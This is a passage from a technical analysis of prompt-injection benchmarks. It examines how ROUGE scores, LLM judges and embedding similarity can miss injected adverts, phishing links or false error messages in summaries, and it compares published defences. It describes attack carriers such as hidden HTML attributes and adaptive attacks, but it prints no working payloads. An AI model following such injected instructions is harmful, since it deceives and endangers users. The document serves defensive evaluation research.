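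All the arithmetic about length assumes that "Rouge-1" means F1, but the paper doesn't specify F1, recall or precision. If the score is recall, extra words can't lower it, so the length hypothesis is wrong and the fall means that the defended summaries contained fewer of the headline's words. The ranking of models is weak, indirect evidence for F1, because the chat models score lower than Flan-UL2, whereas recall would favour them if they wrote longer summaries.

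The public code can show which variant the benchmark uses. Ecosyste.ms' *Open-Prompt-Injection*, an index entry for the repository, dates the repository's creation to October 2023 and its latest recorded update to January 2025. Testing the length hypothesis also requires the outputs, either from stored runs or from a new run of the 100 target examples with and without each defence. Counting words and reporting precision and recall separately would be a good start. If GPT-4 only added words, precision would fall while recall held steady. If the summaries lost content, recall should fall too, but a change of vocabulary would have the same effect, so someone would still have to read a sample.

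### Newer models and attacks

The benchmark's ten models date from 2023 and include GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, PaLM 2, Bard and Llama 2. Their ASVs are weak evidence of how vulnerable current models are, but the ceiling and the effect of output length come from the scoring method, so they apply to any model.

Combined Attack is still in use. In *PIArena*, a platform for testing attacks and defences, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) use it to represent attacks that follow a set template. They classify Open-Prompt-Injection as a static benchmark because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the defence. Their own attack rewrites the injected text after each failure, and they report that attack success rates are still high for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They also use the platform to run defences on existing benchmarks. None of the eight defences in their main set-up is among the five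 above. For summaries, they use ROUGE-L and measure attack success separately.

Anyone who reruns Open-Prompt-Injection with a newer model should measure PNA-I again with that model and the same prompts. A model that writes longer summaries, or words them less like headlines, could have a PNA-I of 0.30. An ASV of 0.30 would then mean the attack had succeeded almost every time.

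## BIPIA: what ROUGE-1 recall leaves out

BIPIA, the Benchmark for Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks, measures utility with ROUGE-1 recall. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, use it to check whether a defence harms a model's normal work, and they conclude that their best defences preserve output quality. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because recall can't fall when a model only adds text, and the published values average summarisation with four other tasks.

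"Indirect" means that the attack arrives in outside content, such as an email or a web page. The benchmark covers five tasks. The ASRs in the table are for GPT-4 with no defence.

| Task | Source | Test documents | Attacked test prompts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about emails | OpenAI Evals | 50 | 11,250 | 0.15 |
| Questions about news pages | NewsQA | 100 | 22,500 | 0.28 |
| Questions about tables | WikiTableQuestions | 100 | 22,500 | 0.35 |
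| Summarisation | XSum | 100 | 22,500 | 0.39 |
| Questions about code | Stack Overflow | 50 | 7,500 | 0.29 |

For summarisation, each of the 100 news articles is paired with 75 malicious instructions, and each instruction is placed at the beginning, middle and end of the article. Some instructions are for unrelated tasks, such as sentiment analysis. Others are meant to change the form of the model's answer, for example by encoding it or translating it into a rare language. A third group is meant to spread scams, advertising or misinformation. Yi and colleagues use a mixture of rules, an LLM judge and automatic language detection to decide whether an attack succeeded.

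BIPIA reports an average ASR of 0.20 for summarisation across 25 models, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for questions about emails, news pages and tables. It suggests that the prompt layout may be the cause. The question prompts end with the user's question, whereas nothing follows the article in the summarisation prompt, so an instruction at the end of the article is the last thing the model reads. This result is compatible with the low summarisation scores in Open-Prompt-Injection because those were for summaries that the attacker had requested, whereas in BIPIA the user requests the summary.

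### Why recall suits questions better than summaries

To assess utility, Yi and colleagues built a version of the prompts without malicious instructions and computed ROUGE-1 recall between each response and the dataset's target answer. Their stated aim was to measure how much of the target information appears in the output.

That is a sensible aim for questions with short answers. Suppose the target is "1998" and the model replies "according to the table the team won its first title in 1998". Recall is 1.00, as it should be for a correct answer. Precision is 1/12 and F1 is 0.15 only because the model wrote a full sentence, so F1 would mostly measure how wordy the model is. Recall also avoids the problem with Open-Prompt-Injection's defences, where a few extra words might account for the whole drop in score.

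Summaries are different because leaving things out is part of the task. Suppose a one-sentence XSum reference has 20 words, 15 of which occur in a 400-word article. A 25-word summary that matches nine of the reference's words has a recall of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.40. A model that returns the whole article gets a much higher recall, 0.75, even though its F1 is only 0.07.

Harmful additions don't lower ROUGE-1 recall either. In the harbour-bridge example, the summary with the advert has the same recall as the faithful one, 0.80. A summary could also repeat the reference sentence and then deny it, with no loss of recall.

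Recall's insensitivity to added text can't hide an injection in BIPIA's own tables, because Yi and colleagues compute recall only on clean prompts and count attacks separately. It would become a serious problem if someone reused the metric on attacked outputs. An appended scam link would leave recall unchanged, while a summary encoded in Base64 would score about zero. Both attacks succeed, but most users would probably consider the scam link more dangerous.

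A fall in recall suggests that the answer lost information, used different words or got shorter. Steady or rising recall is weaker evidence that the answer kept its information, because a longer answer has more chances to match the reference's words, which can offset lost content in the score.

### Defences that change only the prompt

Two of the defences need no access to the model's parameters. In-context learning adds examples to the prompt in which the response ignores instructions hidden in the outside content. Multi-turn dialogue moves the outside content to an earlier turn and leaves the user's instruction in the current one. Both also include an explicit reminder not to follow instructions in the outside content.

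| Model | Recall: no defence | Recall: in-context | Recall: multi-turn | Summarisation ASR: no defence | Summarisation ASR: in-context | Summarisation ASR: multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6985 | 0.6590 | 0.7201 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.6554 | 0.6289 | 0.6786 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.6187 | 0.6065 | 0.6084 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.6134 | 0.6025 | 0.6274 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

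Multi-turn dialogue defends summarisation better than in-context learning on all four models, and on GPT-4 it cuts the ASR by more than half. Its recall is also higher on all four. The choice between these two defences therefore depends little on how much one trusts recall.

It is harder to tell whether either defence makes summaries worse, because the recall columns pool all five tasks and summarisation supplies only 100 of the 400 test documents. If the pool weights documents equally, GPT-4's loss of 0.04 with in-context examples could come from a fall of about 0.16 on summaries and no change elsewhere. It could also come entirely from the other four tasks, with summaries unchanged or slightly better. The ASRs are pooled too, but Yi and colleagues also publish them for each task.

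The gain of 0.02 with multi-turn dialogue could be due to chance. If the standard deviation is 0.35, which is plausible because many short answers will score either 0 or 1, the standard error of an average over 400 documents is nearly 0.02. Comparing the same documents with and without the defence would reduce the uncertainty, but that requires the scores for each document.

In-context learning lowers recall on all four models, so the drop seems less likely to be chance. The examples come from BIPIA's training set. If they use the dataset's own short answers, the model may imitate them and write shorter responses, which have fewer chances to match the reference. But a real loss of accuracy would also lower recall. Yi and colleagues single out in-context learning as the exception to comparable performance in their main results, but write in an appendix that adding examples has no significant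 effect on ROUGE.

### Fine-tuning: steady recall and a collapse on MT-Bench

The other defence changes the model. Yi and colleagues add two new tokens that mark where outside content begins and ends, and fine-tune the model on attacked prompts paired with responses that ignore the attack. They compare three sources for those responses: the dataset's labels, the original model's answers to the clean prompts, and GPT-4's answers to the same prompts.

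Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the five tasks don't use, so the BIPIA paper also uses MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that tests multi-turn conversation, with answers scored out of ten.

| Model | Source of training answers | Recall | MT-Bench | Summarisation ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | no fine-tuning | 0.6187 | 4.81 | 0.212 |
| Vicuna-7B | dataset labels | 0.5306 | 4.29 | 0.005 |
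| Vicuna-7B | original model | 0.6122 | 4.57 | 0.004 |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 | 0.6260 | 4.83 | 0.004 |
| Vicuna-13B | no fine-tuning | 0.6134 | 5.21 | 0.205 |
| Vicuna-13B | dataset labels | 0.6109 | 1.66 | 0.006 |
| Vicuna-13B | original model | 0.6240 | 4.34 | 0.003 |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | 0.6337 | 4.55 | 0.004 |

All three versions of the defence nearly eliminate successful attacks on summarisation. However, Vicuna-13B trained on labels loses more than two-thirds of its MT-Bench score while its ROUGE-1 recall falls by only 0.0025, so recall alone would not show the loss.

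The table can't establish that recall missed a collapse in summary quality, because MT-Bench doesn't use the BIPIA prompts. A model could lose the ability to hold a conversation and still write decent one-sentence summaries, especially after training on 900 articles paired with such summaries. The result does establish that recall on the tasks used for training is no guide to how the model's other abilities changed. To judge the summaries, someone would have to read them, or at least publish recall, precision and length for the summarization task alone.

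With the same labels, the smaller model, Vicuna-7B, loses 0.09 of recall but only 0.52 on MT-Bench. Recall barely changed for the larger model. Yi and colleagues explain that training on labels makes answers "rigid and lacking in explanation", which affects ROUGE.

The labels are the same kind of text as the references, so training on them should make outputs more like the references, and F1 may well have risen even though recall fell. The two measures can rank the same answers differently. Against a 20-word reference, as before, a 60-word answer with 11 matches has a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 22/80 = 0.28, while a 20-word answer with eight matches has a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.40. Vicuna-7B's recall might therefore have fallen partly because its outputs became shorter rather than worse, although this doesn't explain why Vicuna-13B had no such fall.

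Recall and MT-Bench rank the three training sources in the same order on both models, with GPT-4's answers first. They differ on whether fine-tuning does any harm. Training Vicuna-13B on GPT-4's answers raises recall from 0.6134 to 0.6337 but lowers MT-Bench from 5.21 to 4.55, a loss of 13%. The higher recall doesn't necessarily mean better summaries. GPT-4 itself has a recall of 0.6985, and a model trained on its answers may pick up its phrasing and length along with any improvement in content.

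Yi and colleagues describe this as "little decline", which is accurate for Vicuna-7B. For the larger model, the claim that the defence preserves output quality seems too strong. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that fine-tuning may affect performance on general tasks.

### How later studies measure utility on BIPIA

The benchmark and its models date from 2023, so the ASRs are weak evidence about current systems. But the documents and attacks are still in use, and five papers from 2025 and 2026 take other approaches to utility.

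Some papers use BIPIA only to test security. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original benchmark, reports that its detector cuts GPT-3.5-Turbo's ASR from 33.57% to 0.12%. The detector removes suspicious documents before the model reads them, so the loss to users is the share of harmless documents it removes. Recall on the remaining documents would not measure that loss. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses BIPIA as a yes-or-no detection set with 175,000 attack rows and 1,200 benign ones. A detector that always answered "attack" would be right 99.3% of the time, so it makes sense that the paper measures overblocking on a separate set of benign texts.

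*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) removes instructions from outside content and passes on the rest. With GPT-4o, this lowers the ASR on BIPIA's summarisation task from 61.5% to 3.5%. On a different benchmark, SEP, the paper uses BERTScore and ROUGE-L as proxies for utility, but it compares the sanitised input with the original input rather than comparing summaries. The sanitiser scores 0.96 on BERTScore and 0.95 on ROUGE-L. A baseline sanitiser scores at least as high on both but lowers the ASR only from 68.25% to 65.12%, so high similarity doesn't show that a sanitiser works.

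Other researchers now use LLM judges to score how well a model does the user's task under attack, which BIPIA's original two measures leave out. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) have a judge grade each response from 0 to 3. A response that does the user's task but also answers the injected one gets 1, whereas recall can't penalise the extra answer. On summarisation, their defence lowers the ASR from 32% to zero and raises the average grade from 45.5% to 69.3% of the maximum. Part of that rise must be the fall in ASR counted again, because the grade also penalises following the injection.

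One result from Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026), in *MIPIAD*, shows the value of a score under attack. Their defence puts a security notice in the prompt when a classifier flags the content, and several LLM judges vote on the responses in English and Bangla. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the defence lowers the ASR from 41% to 11% in English and from 45% to 33% in Bangla, while utility on clean prompts barely changes, from 0.66 to 0.65. The defence therefore does well on both measures in the original BIPIA design, clean utility and ASR, but the share of attacked runs in which the model both resists the injection and completes the user's task falls from 0.19 to 0.02. Perhaps the notice leads the model to refuse or to discuss the threat instead of doing the task. These shares are averages over all five tasks, and the drop isn't typical, since the share rises for five of the seven models.

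Returning to the original metric would not give a clean comparison with the 2023 results either. Das and colleagues left out the questions about news pages, which accounted for a quarter of BIPIA's test documents, because the dataset is no longer available. A new pooled recall without those questions can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 0.6985. Recall for summarisation alone would be more useful, if reported with precision and output length.

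## PIArena: ROUGE-L beside an LLM judge

PIArena, a platform released by Geng and colleagues in April 2026, scores summaries of long documents with ROUGE-L and those of short documents with an LLM judge. The judge is also used to classify each attack as successful or not, so most ROUGE-L scores are reported with an attack success rate. Comparing the two shows that ROUGE-L can stay at its normal level while a large share of attacks succeed. The judge's utility verdicts have a different weakness, because the judge is instructed to ignore whether the summary is correct.

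Three of PIArena's 13 datasets involve summarising. Two have long documents, and PIArena uses 100 items from each: GovReport, a set of reports by the US Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, and MultiNews, a set of clusters of two to ten news articles about the same event. Both have human-written reference summaries. The choice of ROUGE-L follows *LongBench* (2023), a benchmark of how well models handle long texts. The third dataset is Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers, from which PIArena takes 200 short documents. The GovReport documents are on average about ten times as long as Dolly's.

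The injected tasks are divided equally among four kinds. Two ask the model to add either a phishing link or a product recommendation to its answer. The other two ask it to tell the user that access is blocked, for instance because of an unpaid bill, or that a server has failed. By default, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, writes the summaries. The same model is the judge.

### A range of about a tenth

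On clean documents with no defence, the model scores 0.24 on GovReport and 0.19 on MultiNews. These scores are ordinary for these datasets, though low on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight models from 2023 scored between 0.23 and 0.27 on MultiNews in *LongBench*. Seven newer models scored between 0.18 and 0.28 in *PISanitizer* (2025), the paper that introduced one of the defences in PIArena. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score on both datasets, ahead of GPT-5 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. As with Flan-UL2's lead on Gigaword, length and wording probably explain this better than content does.

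The table shows PIArena's results with no attack and under Combined Attack, the template-based attack from Open-Prompt-Injection. PromptArmor, DataFilter and PISanitizer try to remove the injected text before the model reads the document, while SecAlign++ is a fine-tuned model.

| Defence and condition | GovReport ROUGE-L | GovReport ASR | MultiNews ROUGE-L | MultiNews ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
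| None, no attack | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| None, Combined | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| PromptArmor, Combined | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| DataFilter, Combined | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| SecAlign++, Combined | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| PISanitizer, Combined | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

With no defence, the attack succeeds in 89% of runs on GovReport, but ROUGE-L keeps more than half of its clean value. Between no attack and near-total attack success, ROUGE-L falls by only 0.10 on GovReport and 0.06 on MultiNews. If it fell in proportion to ASR, a drop of 0.01 would correspond to about nine percentage points of ASR on GovReport and about 14 on MultiNews. The published scores have two decimals, so a defence could let through one attack in ten with little or no visible change in ROUGE-L. Small differences may also be due to chance. If the scores of single summaries have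 a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.005, which is large enough that a gap of 0.01 between two rows may not reflect a real difference.

The mix of injected tasks probably explains why the score doesn't fall further. A false error message can replace the summary, while a link or a recommendation can appear alongside it. If half of the successful attacks on GovReport replaced the summary with output that scores 0.02, and the other half left ROUGE-L unchanged, the average would be 0.445 × 0.02 + 0.555 × 0.24 = 0.14, which is the reported score. The same calculation for MultiNews gives 0.12, and the reported score is 0.13.

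The judge's results on Dolly fit this account. Under Combined Attack with no defence, it judges that 51% of responses complete the user's task and 96% complete the injected task. These shares add up to 147%, so if the judge is right, at least 47% of responses completed both tasks.

*PISanitizer* includes a more direct test that injects different tasks into the same documents. The test uses Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 0.34 on clean GovReport documents, and the GCG attack, which requires access to the model's parameters.

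| Injected task | ROUGE-L on GovReport | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Give an answer chosen by the attacker | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Do a standard language task, such as sentiment analysis | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Follow an everyday instruction | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Write "Hacked!" | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The attack with an ASR of 0.76 has a higher ROUGE-L than the one with an ASR of 0.19, so ROUGE-L would rank the two in the wrong order. This may be partly because the study counts successes differently for each attack. The "Hacked!" attack succeeds only if the output begins with that word, so an output that contains it further down, or that the attack disrupted in some other way, can have a lower ROUGE-L without adding to the ASR. An LLM judge checks whether the everyday instructions were completed, and it can detect this anywhere in the output.

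### SecAlign++ on MultiNews

In the PIArena results, SecAlign++ gives the clearest example of a score that misses attacks. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) also uses SecAlign++, and the recipe it describes matches the one that Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues call Meta-SecAlign in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025). They insert a random instruction into the data of each training example, then train the model to prefer a response to the user's task over one to the inserted instruction. They put about half of the insertions at the beginning of the data so that the model doesn't just learn to ignore the last sentence.

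| MultiNews condition | ROUGE-L | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| SecAlign++, no attack | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| SecAlign++, Combined | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| SecAlign++, GCG | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| No defence, GCG | 0.11 | 0.63 |

Under Combined Attack, the defended model has the same ROUGE-L score as the undefended model on clean documents, although more than a third of the attacks succeed. Going by ROUGE-L, the defence stops GCG completely, but the attack's ASR is higher with the defence than without it. The judge's false positives can't explain this, since it marks the injected task as completed in only 2% of clean runs.

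A short addition to a long summary barely changes ROUGE-L. If an output and a reference are 250 words each and their longest shared sequence is 50 words, ROUGE-L F1 is 100/500 = 0.20. Adding a 20-word advert that matches nothing in the reference lowers it to 100/520 = 0.19. Even if every summary in the dataset contained such an advert, the average would fall by less than 0.01. The advert does count towards ASR. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful even when the model also completes the user's task, and PIArena's judge has the same effect because it considers the injected task separately.

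*PISanitizer* also tested Meta-SecAlign on MultiNews under GCG, and ROUGE-L fell to 0.06 with an ASR of 0.91. The injected task was to give the attacker's answer, and an attack counted as successful only if the output began with that answer. *PIArena* reports a similar ASR for what appears to be the same defence, but a ROUGE-L of 0.20. The most likely reason for the difference is that *PIArena*'s attacks mostly added to the summary and *PISanitizer*'s mostly replaced it, although the models and settings may also differ.

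### What the judge decides

The judge receives a task and a response, and must answer YES or NO to whether the response completes the task. The task is the user's when measuring utility and the attacker's when measuring ASR. The judge receives no reference summary and, according to its prompt, need not "consider the correctness of the task or response".

Under these instructions, the false harbour-bridge summary should pass, because it is still a summary even though it says the council rejected the repairs. The summaries with the preface and the advert should also pass. The advert would count only in the second question, where the judge checks for the injected task. The judge's utility score is therefore no better than ROUGE-L at detecting added text. In principle it is worse at detecting a wrong fact, which at least reduces the overlap that ROUGE-L measures by a word or two. The judge is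 better at distinguishing summaries from other kinds of text.

Geng and colleagues checked the judge by reading 100 random samples and found that it was 98% accurate. With 100 samples, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99%. They describe the check while explaining why some clean runs have a non-zero ASR, so it is weaker evidence about the judge's utility verdicts than about its ASR verdicts. If the samples came evenly from all the datasets' documents, only about 12 would have been Dolly summaries.

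### One defence on both measures

Without any attack, SecAlign++ looks harmless by ROUGE-L and costly by the judge.

| Dataset | Measure | No defence | SecAlign++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| MultiNews | ROUGE-L | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Dolly summaries | LLM judge | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Since the judge disregards correctness, 0.71 doesn't mean that 29% of the summaries contained errors. It means that the judge didn't accept 29% of the responses as completing the task. The documents differ between the measures, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and there are several possible explanations:

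- The defence may do more damage on Dolly's short documents than on long ones.
- The defended model may sometimes return nothing. Chen and colleagues found that training with every insertion at the end of the data could make a model ignore the user's request and produce an empty output. Their later recipe is meant to prevent this.
- The model may write about the document without summarising it, for example by copying a passage or commenting on it. Such a response shares many words with the reference, so ROUGE-L would hardly change.
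- The judge may be reacting to a change in output style. It is the same model that wrote the undefended summaries, and LLM judges can favour their own way of writing.
- The two columns may come from different base models. Chen and colleagues released weights for defended versions of two Llama models. If PIArena used one of these, the table compares Llama with Qwen as well as a defended model with an undefended one.

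The ROUGE-L scores limit how common empty outputs can be. If 28% of the GovReport summaries were missing and the rest scored the normal 0.24, the average would be 0.72 × 0.24 = 0.17. The actual average of 0.22 allows for about 8% missing, and the MultiNews score gives no sign of any. Empty outputs could explain the Dolly result only if they were much rarer on long documents. The scores don't put the same limit on off-topic or copied text.

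Bias in the judge can't fully explain SecAlign++'s lower scores either, because it also scores below the undefended model on tasks that the judge doesn't score. On passage retrieval, where the model identifies the paragraph that matches a summary, it scores 0.87, compared with 1.00 for the undefended model. On code completion, it scores 0.22, compared with 0.61. A different base model could account for some of this, but in *PISanitizer*, where the undefended model is also a Llama, Meta-SecAlign still lowers code completion from 0.42 to 0.24. ROUGE-L falls by only 0.01 on each summarisation dataset in that study. The defence therefore probably does reduce performance, and a steady ROUGE-L is weak evidence that long summaries are unaffected.

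PIArena's average utility across all 13 datasets makes ROUGE-L and the LLM judge look more comparable than they are. Dolly's loss of 0.28 counts fourteen times as much in the average as GovReport's loss of 0.02. If a defence made every GovReport and MultiNews summary worthless, the average would fall by only (0.24 + 0.19)/13 = 0.03, whereas making every Dolly summary worthless would lower it by 0.08.

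The judge also gives SecAlign++ higher utility scores on attacked Dolly documents than on clean ones. The scores are 0.72 under the Direct attack, which uses the injected task without a template, 0.76 under Combined Attack and 0.85 under the adaptive Strategy attack. Chance could explain the first two increases. The increase of 0.14 under Strategy is more than three standard errors with 200 documents, so it needs another explanation.

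One possible explanation is the training data. Every example in the recipe contains an injection, so the model is less familiar with clean documents and might do the user's task more reliably when there is an injection to ignore. However, Chen and colleagues saw the opposite on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use, where their defended 70-billion-parameter model completed 84.5% of tasks without an attack and 79.5% with one. Another possibility is that injections lead to longer responses, which the judge more readily accepts as complete.

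The higher utility doesn't mean users are better off. Under the Strategy attack, utility is 0.85 and the ASR is 0.35, so at least a fifth of the responses completed both tasks (0.85 + 0.35 − 1 = 0.20). More than half of the successful attacks therefore came with a summary that the judge accepted as finished.

### How refusals enter the average

Four of PIArena's defences are detectors. They don't change the document or the model, but reject the request if they find an injection. When a detector rejects a clean document by mistake, the user gets no summary, and the refusal enters the average utility as a score near zero. If r is the share of documents rejected, q the average score of the remaining summaries and s the score of a refusal, then

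$$\text{average}=(1-r)\,q+r\,s\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{q-\text{average}}{q-s}$$

DataSentinel, one of the detectors, has an average ROUGE-L of 0.06 on clean GovReport documents. If the documents it accepts score the usual 0.24 and a refusal scores zero, it rejected 0.18/0.24 = 75% of the clean documents. But a refusal may score above zero because it may share a few common words with the reference. AttentionTracker, another detector, scores 0.02 on the same documents, and *PISanitizer* reports that AttentionTracker rejected all of them. If a refusal scores 0.02, DataSentinel's estimated rejection rate rises to 0.18/0.22 = 82%.

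The average of 0.06 here reflects a detector that leaves most users with no summary and gives the rest a normal one, but a model that summarised every report terribly could have the same average. The two problems have different remedies, such as changing the detector's threshold for the first. The main results table lists only utility and ASR, so readers have to infer the rejection rate by assuming that the accepted documents are typical. If DataSentinel mostly accepts shorter reports, and those are easier to summarise, q will be higher than 0.24 and the rejection rate will also be higher.

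DataSentinel averages 0.16 on MultiNews. If we take AttentionTracker's 0.03 as the score of a refusal, that implies a rejection rate of about 19%. *PISanitizer* reports that DataSentinel rejected every clean document in both datasets, which is roughly compatible with the average of 0.06 on GovReport but not with 0.16 on MultiNews. The studies may have used different versions of the detector or prepared the documents differently. Publishing the rejection rate would at least make the disagreement visible.

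Refusal rates are easier to estimate from the judge's scores than from ROUGE-L, because the judge gives nearly every ordinary Dolly summary a 1 and should give a refusal a 0. AttentionTracker's score of 0.33 on clean Dolly documents therefore means it rejected about two-thirds of them. PromptGuard's 0.91 implies it rejected about 8%.

PIArena does not report utility for detectors on attacked documents. Geng and colleagues explain that the measurement would be meaningless because a flagged document produces no response. This is reasonable, since detectors are meant to reject malicious documents, and a score of zero would count a correct rejection as a failure. But the omission hides two things that matter to users.

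Detectors miss some attacks, and when they do, there is a summary to score. *PISanitizer* found that PromptGuard misses 93% of Combined attacks on GovReport. Multiplying that by the undefended ASR of 0.89 gives 0.83, which matches the ASR that PIArena reports for PromptGuard. If about 93 of 100 documents go through with an average ROUGE-L of 0.14 and the other seven score zero, utility under attack is about 0.13, which is a meaningful but bad score.

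The other is what users lose when a detector succeeds. A perfect detector rejects every report that contains an injection, so anyone who can insert one can prevent users from getting a summary. PISanitizer, which removes the suspicious text and passes on the rest, keeps ROUGE-L at 0.24 under the same attack. An empty cell for detectors doesn't show this advantage. Publishing the rejection rate on clean and attacked documents, along with the score of the remaining summaries, would show the difference without counting correct rejections as bad summaries.

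### The zeros under the Strategy attack

Under the Strategy attack, PIArena reports a ROUGE-L of 0.0 on both GovReport and MultiNews, with no defence and with each of the four defences that aren't detectors. Successful attacks can't explain these zeros. With DataFilter, the ASR on GovReport is only 0.11. If the other 89% of runs scored 0.23, as summaries of clean documents do, the average would be at least 0.89 × 0.23 = 0.20. Even complete hijacks score 0.02 or 0.03 in *PISanitizer*.

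All six long-document datasets, not just the summarization ones, have a utility of 0.0 under the Strategy attack. They include datasets scored by answer F1, retrieval accuracy and code similarity. The seven datasets scored by the LLM judge have utilities between 0.28 and 0.91. The six with zeros all use *LongBench* metrics, so the evaluation probably didn't compute or record those metrics for this attack. This explanation is inferred only from the pattern, and the zeros remain unexplained.

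The six zeros affect one of the paper's conclusions. In discussing the attack, Geng and colleagues write that SecAlign++ has "only 45% utility", but that average includes the zeros. Over the seven judged datasets, the average is 0.83, higher than the same defence's 0.77 on clean documents from those datasets. The ASRs come from the judge, so the zeros are no reason to doubt them. Anyone citing a utility figure for this attack should first check the platform's public code and the version of the paper published in the ACL proceedings in July 2026.

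## Hidden text in web pages: comparing attacked summaries with clean ones

Web pages rarely come with reference summaries, so Verma and Yadav (2025) scored how closely each attacked summary matched a clean summary of the same page. Two models summarised about 140 pages with and without hidden instructions, and the researchers judged by hand whether each injection had succeeded. Both models' similarity scores are low, but that doesn't necessarily mean the attacks interfered heavily. Most of the difference that ROUGE-L picks up comes from pages where the injection failed, and the study doesn't measure how much two summaries of the same clean page differ.

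The dataset has 280 static pages, half of them clean and half with an injection. The hidden text sits in parts of the HTML that a visitor doesn't see, such as meta tags (information for browsers and search engines), alt attributes (descriptions of images) and aria-label attributes (names that screen readers read out for buttons and links). An automated browser opened each page and extracted its raw HTML and visible text. The models were Llama 4 Scout from Meta and Gemma 9B IT from Google.

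One of the two similarity scores is ROUGE-L. The other is the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings from SBERT, a type of model that turns a whole sentence or short text into a single vector. If u and v are the vectors of two summaries, then

$$\cos(\mathbf u,\mathbf v)=\frac{\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf v}{\lVert\mathbf u\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96. Unlike BERTScore, sentence-embedding similarity makes only one comparison per pair of texts, so it is fairly tolerant of rewording but doesn't show which part of a summary changed.

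| Model | Mean ROUGE-L | Mean embedding similarity | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.301 | 0.698 | 29.3% |
| Gemma 9B IT | 0.327 | 0.695 | 15.7% |

With 140 pairs per model, the ASRs correspond to 41 successful injections for Llama and 22 for the other model. The gap is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The similarity scores barely differ between the models. ROUGE-L differs by 0.026, and embedding similarity is very slightly higher for Llama, even though nearly twice as many attacks succeeded against it.

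### How much of the difference comes from failed attacks

The published averages are enough to put a limit on what the successful attacks can explain. Let p be the ASR, s the average similarity of the pairs where the injection succeeded, and f the average of the pairs where it failed. Then

$$\text{mean}=p\,s+(1-p)\,f\qquad\text{so}\qquad f\le\frac{\text{mean}}{1-p}$$

because ROUGE-L can't be negative. For Llama, the limit is 0.301/0.707 = 0.43. Even if all 41 successful injections had produced summaries without a single word in common with the clean ones, the other 99 pairs would average at most 0.43. For Gemma, the 118 failed injections average at most 0.327/0.843 = 0.39.

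Failed injections account for at least 58% of the total shortfall from a perfect score of 1.00 for Llama, and at least 77% for Gemma. The real shares are probably higher, because a hijacked summary usually shares some words with the clean one. If the pairs with successful injections averaged 0.20, the pairs with failed injections would average 0.34 for Llama and 0.35 for Gemma.

The limit assumes that the hand labels are right. An annotator could miss a subtle change and record a successful attack as a failure. But for the true failures to average 0.80 on Llama, the real attack success rate would have to be at least 62%, so the annotators would have to have missed at least 46 successes among 140 pages, which seems unlikely.

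Embedding similarity supports the same conclusion less firmly. If every successful attack on Llama had scored zero, the failed ones could average as much as 0.99, so the successful attacks could in principle explain nearly the whole shortfall. For Gemma, the corresponding figure is 0.82. These limits are approximate because cosines can be slightly negative. In practice, a summary would score zero only if it were unrelated to the clean one, and not every successful attack has that effect.

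### Random word choice and extra text

Random word choice could produce much of the difference between the clean summary and a summary from a failed attack. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures this effect by repeating identical prompts and calculating the Jaccard similarity of the answers (the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either). At temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, average similarity was 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, similarity was below 0.52 in every condition.

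If two texts have the same number of distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.50 means that each shares two-thirds of its vocabulary with the other. ROUGE-L also depends on word order, so it would usually be lower. A score of 0.4 between two clean summaries is therefore plausible at ordinary settings, although these figures don't prove that Verma and Yadav's models varied that much.

The injected page also contains more text than the clean one, so a model can ignore the instruction and still write a different summary. In the drift experiments, changing the input slightly at temperature 0 raised the average share of distinct answers from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing model outputs, gives a more informal example. Adding "please" to one prompt produced an answer with 35% word overlap with the original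 answer, and adding a full stop produced one with 33%. Running the same prompt twice would also have produced some of that difference.

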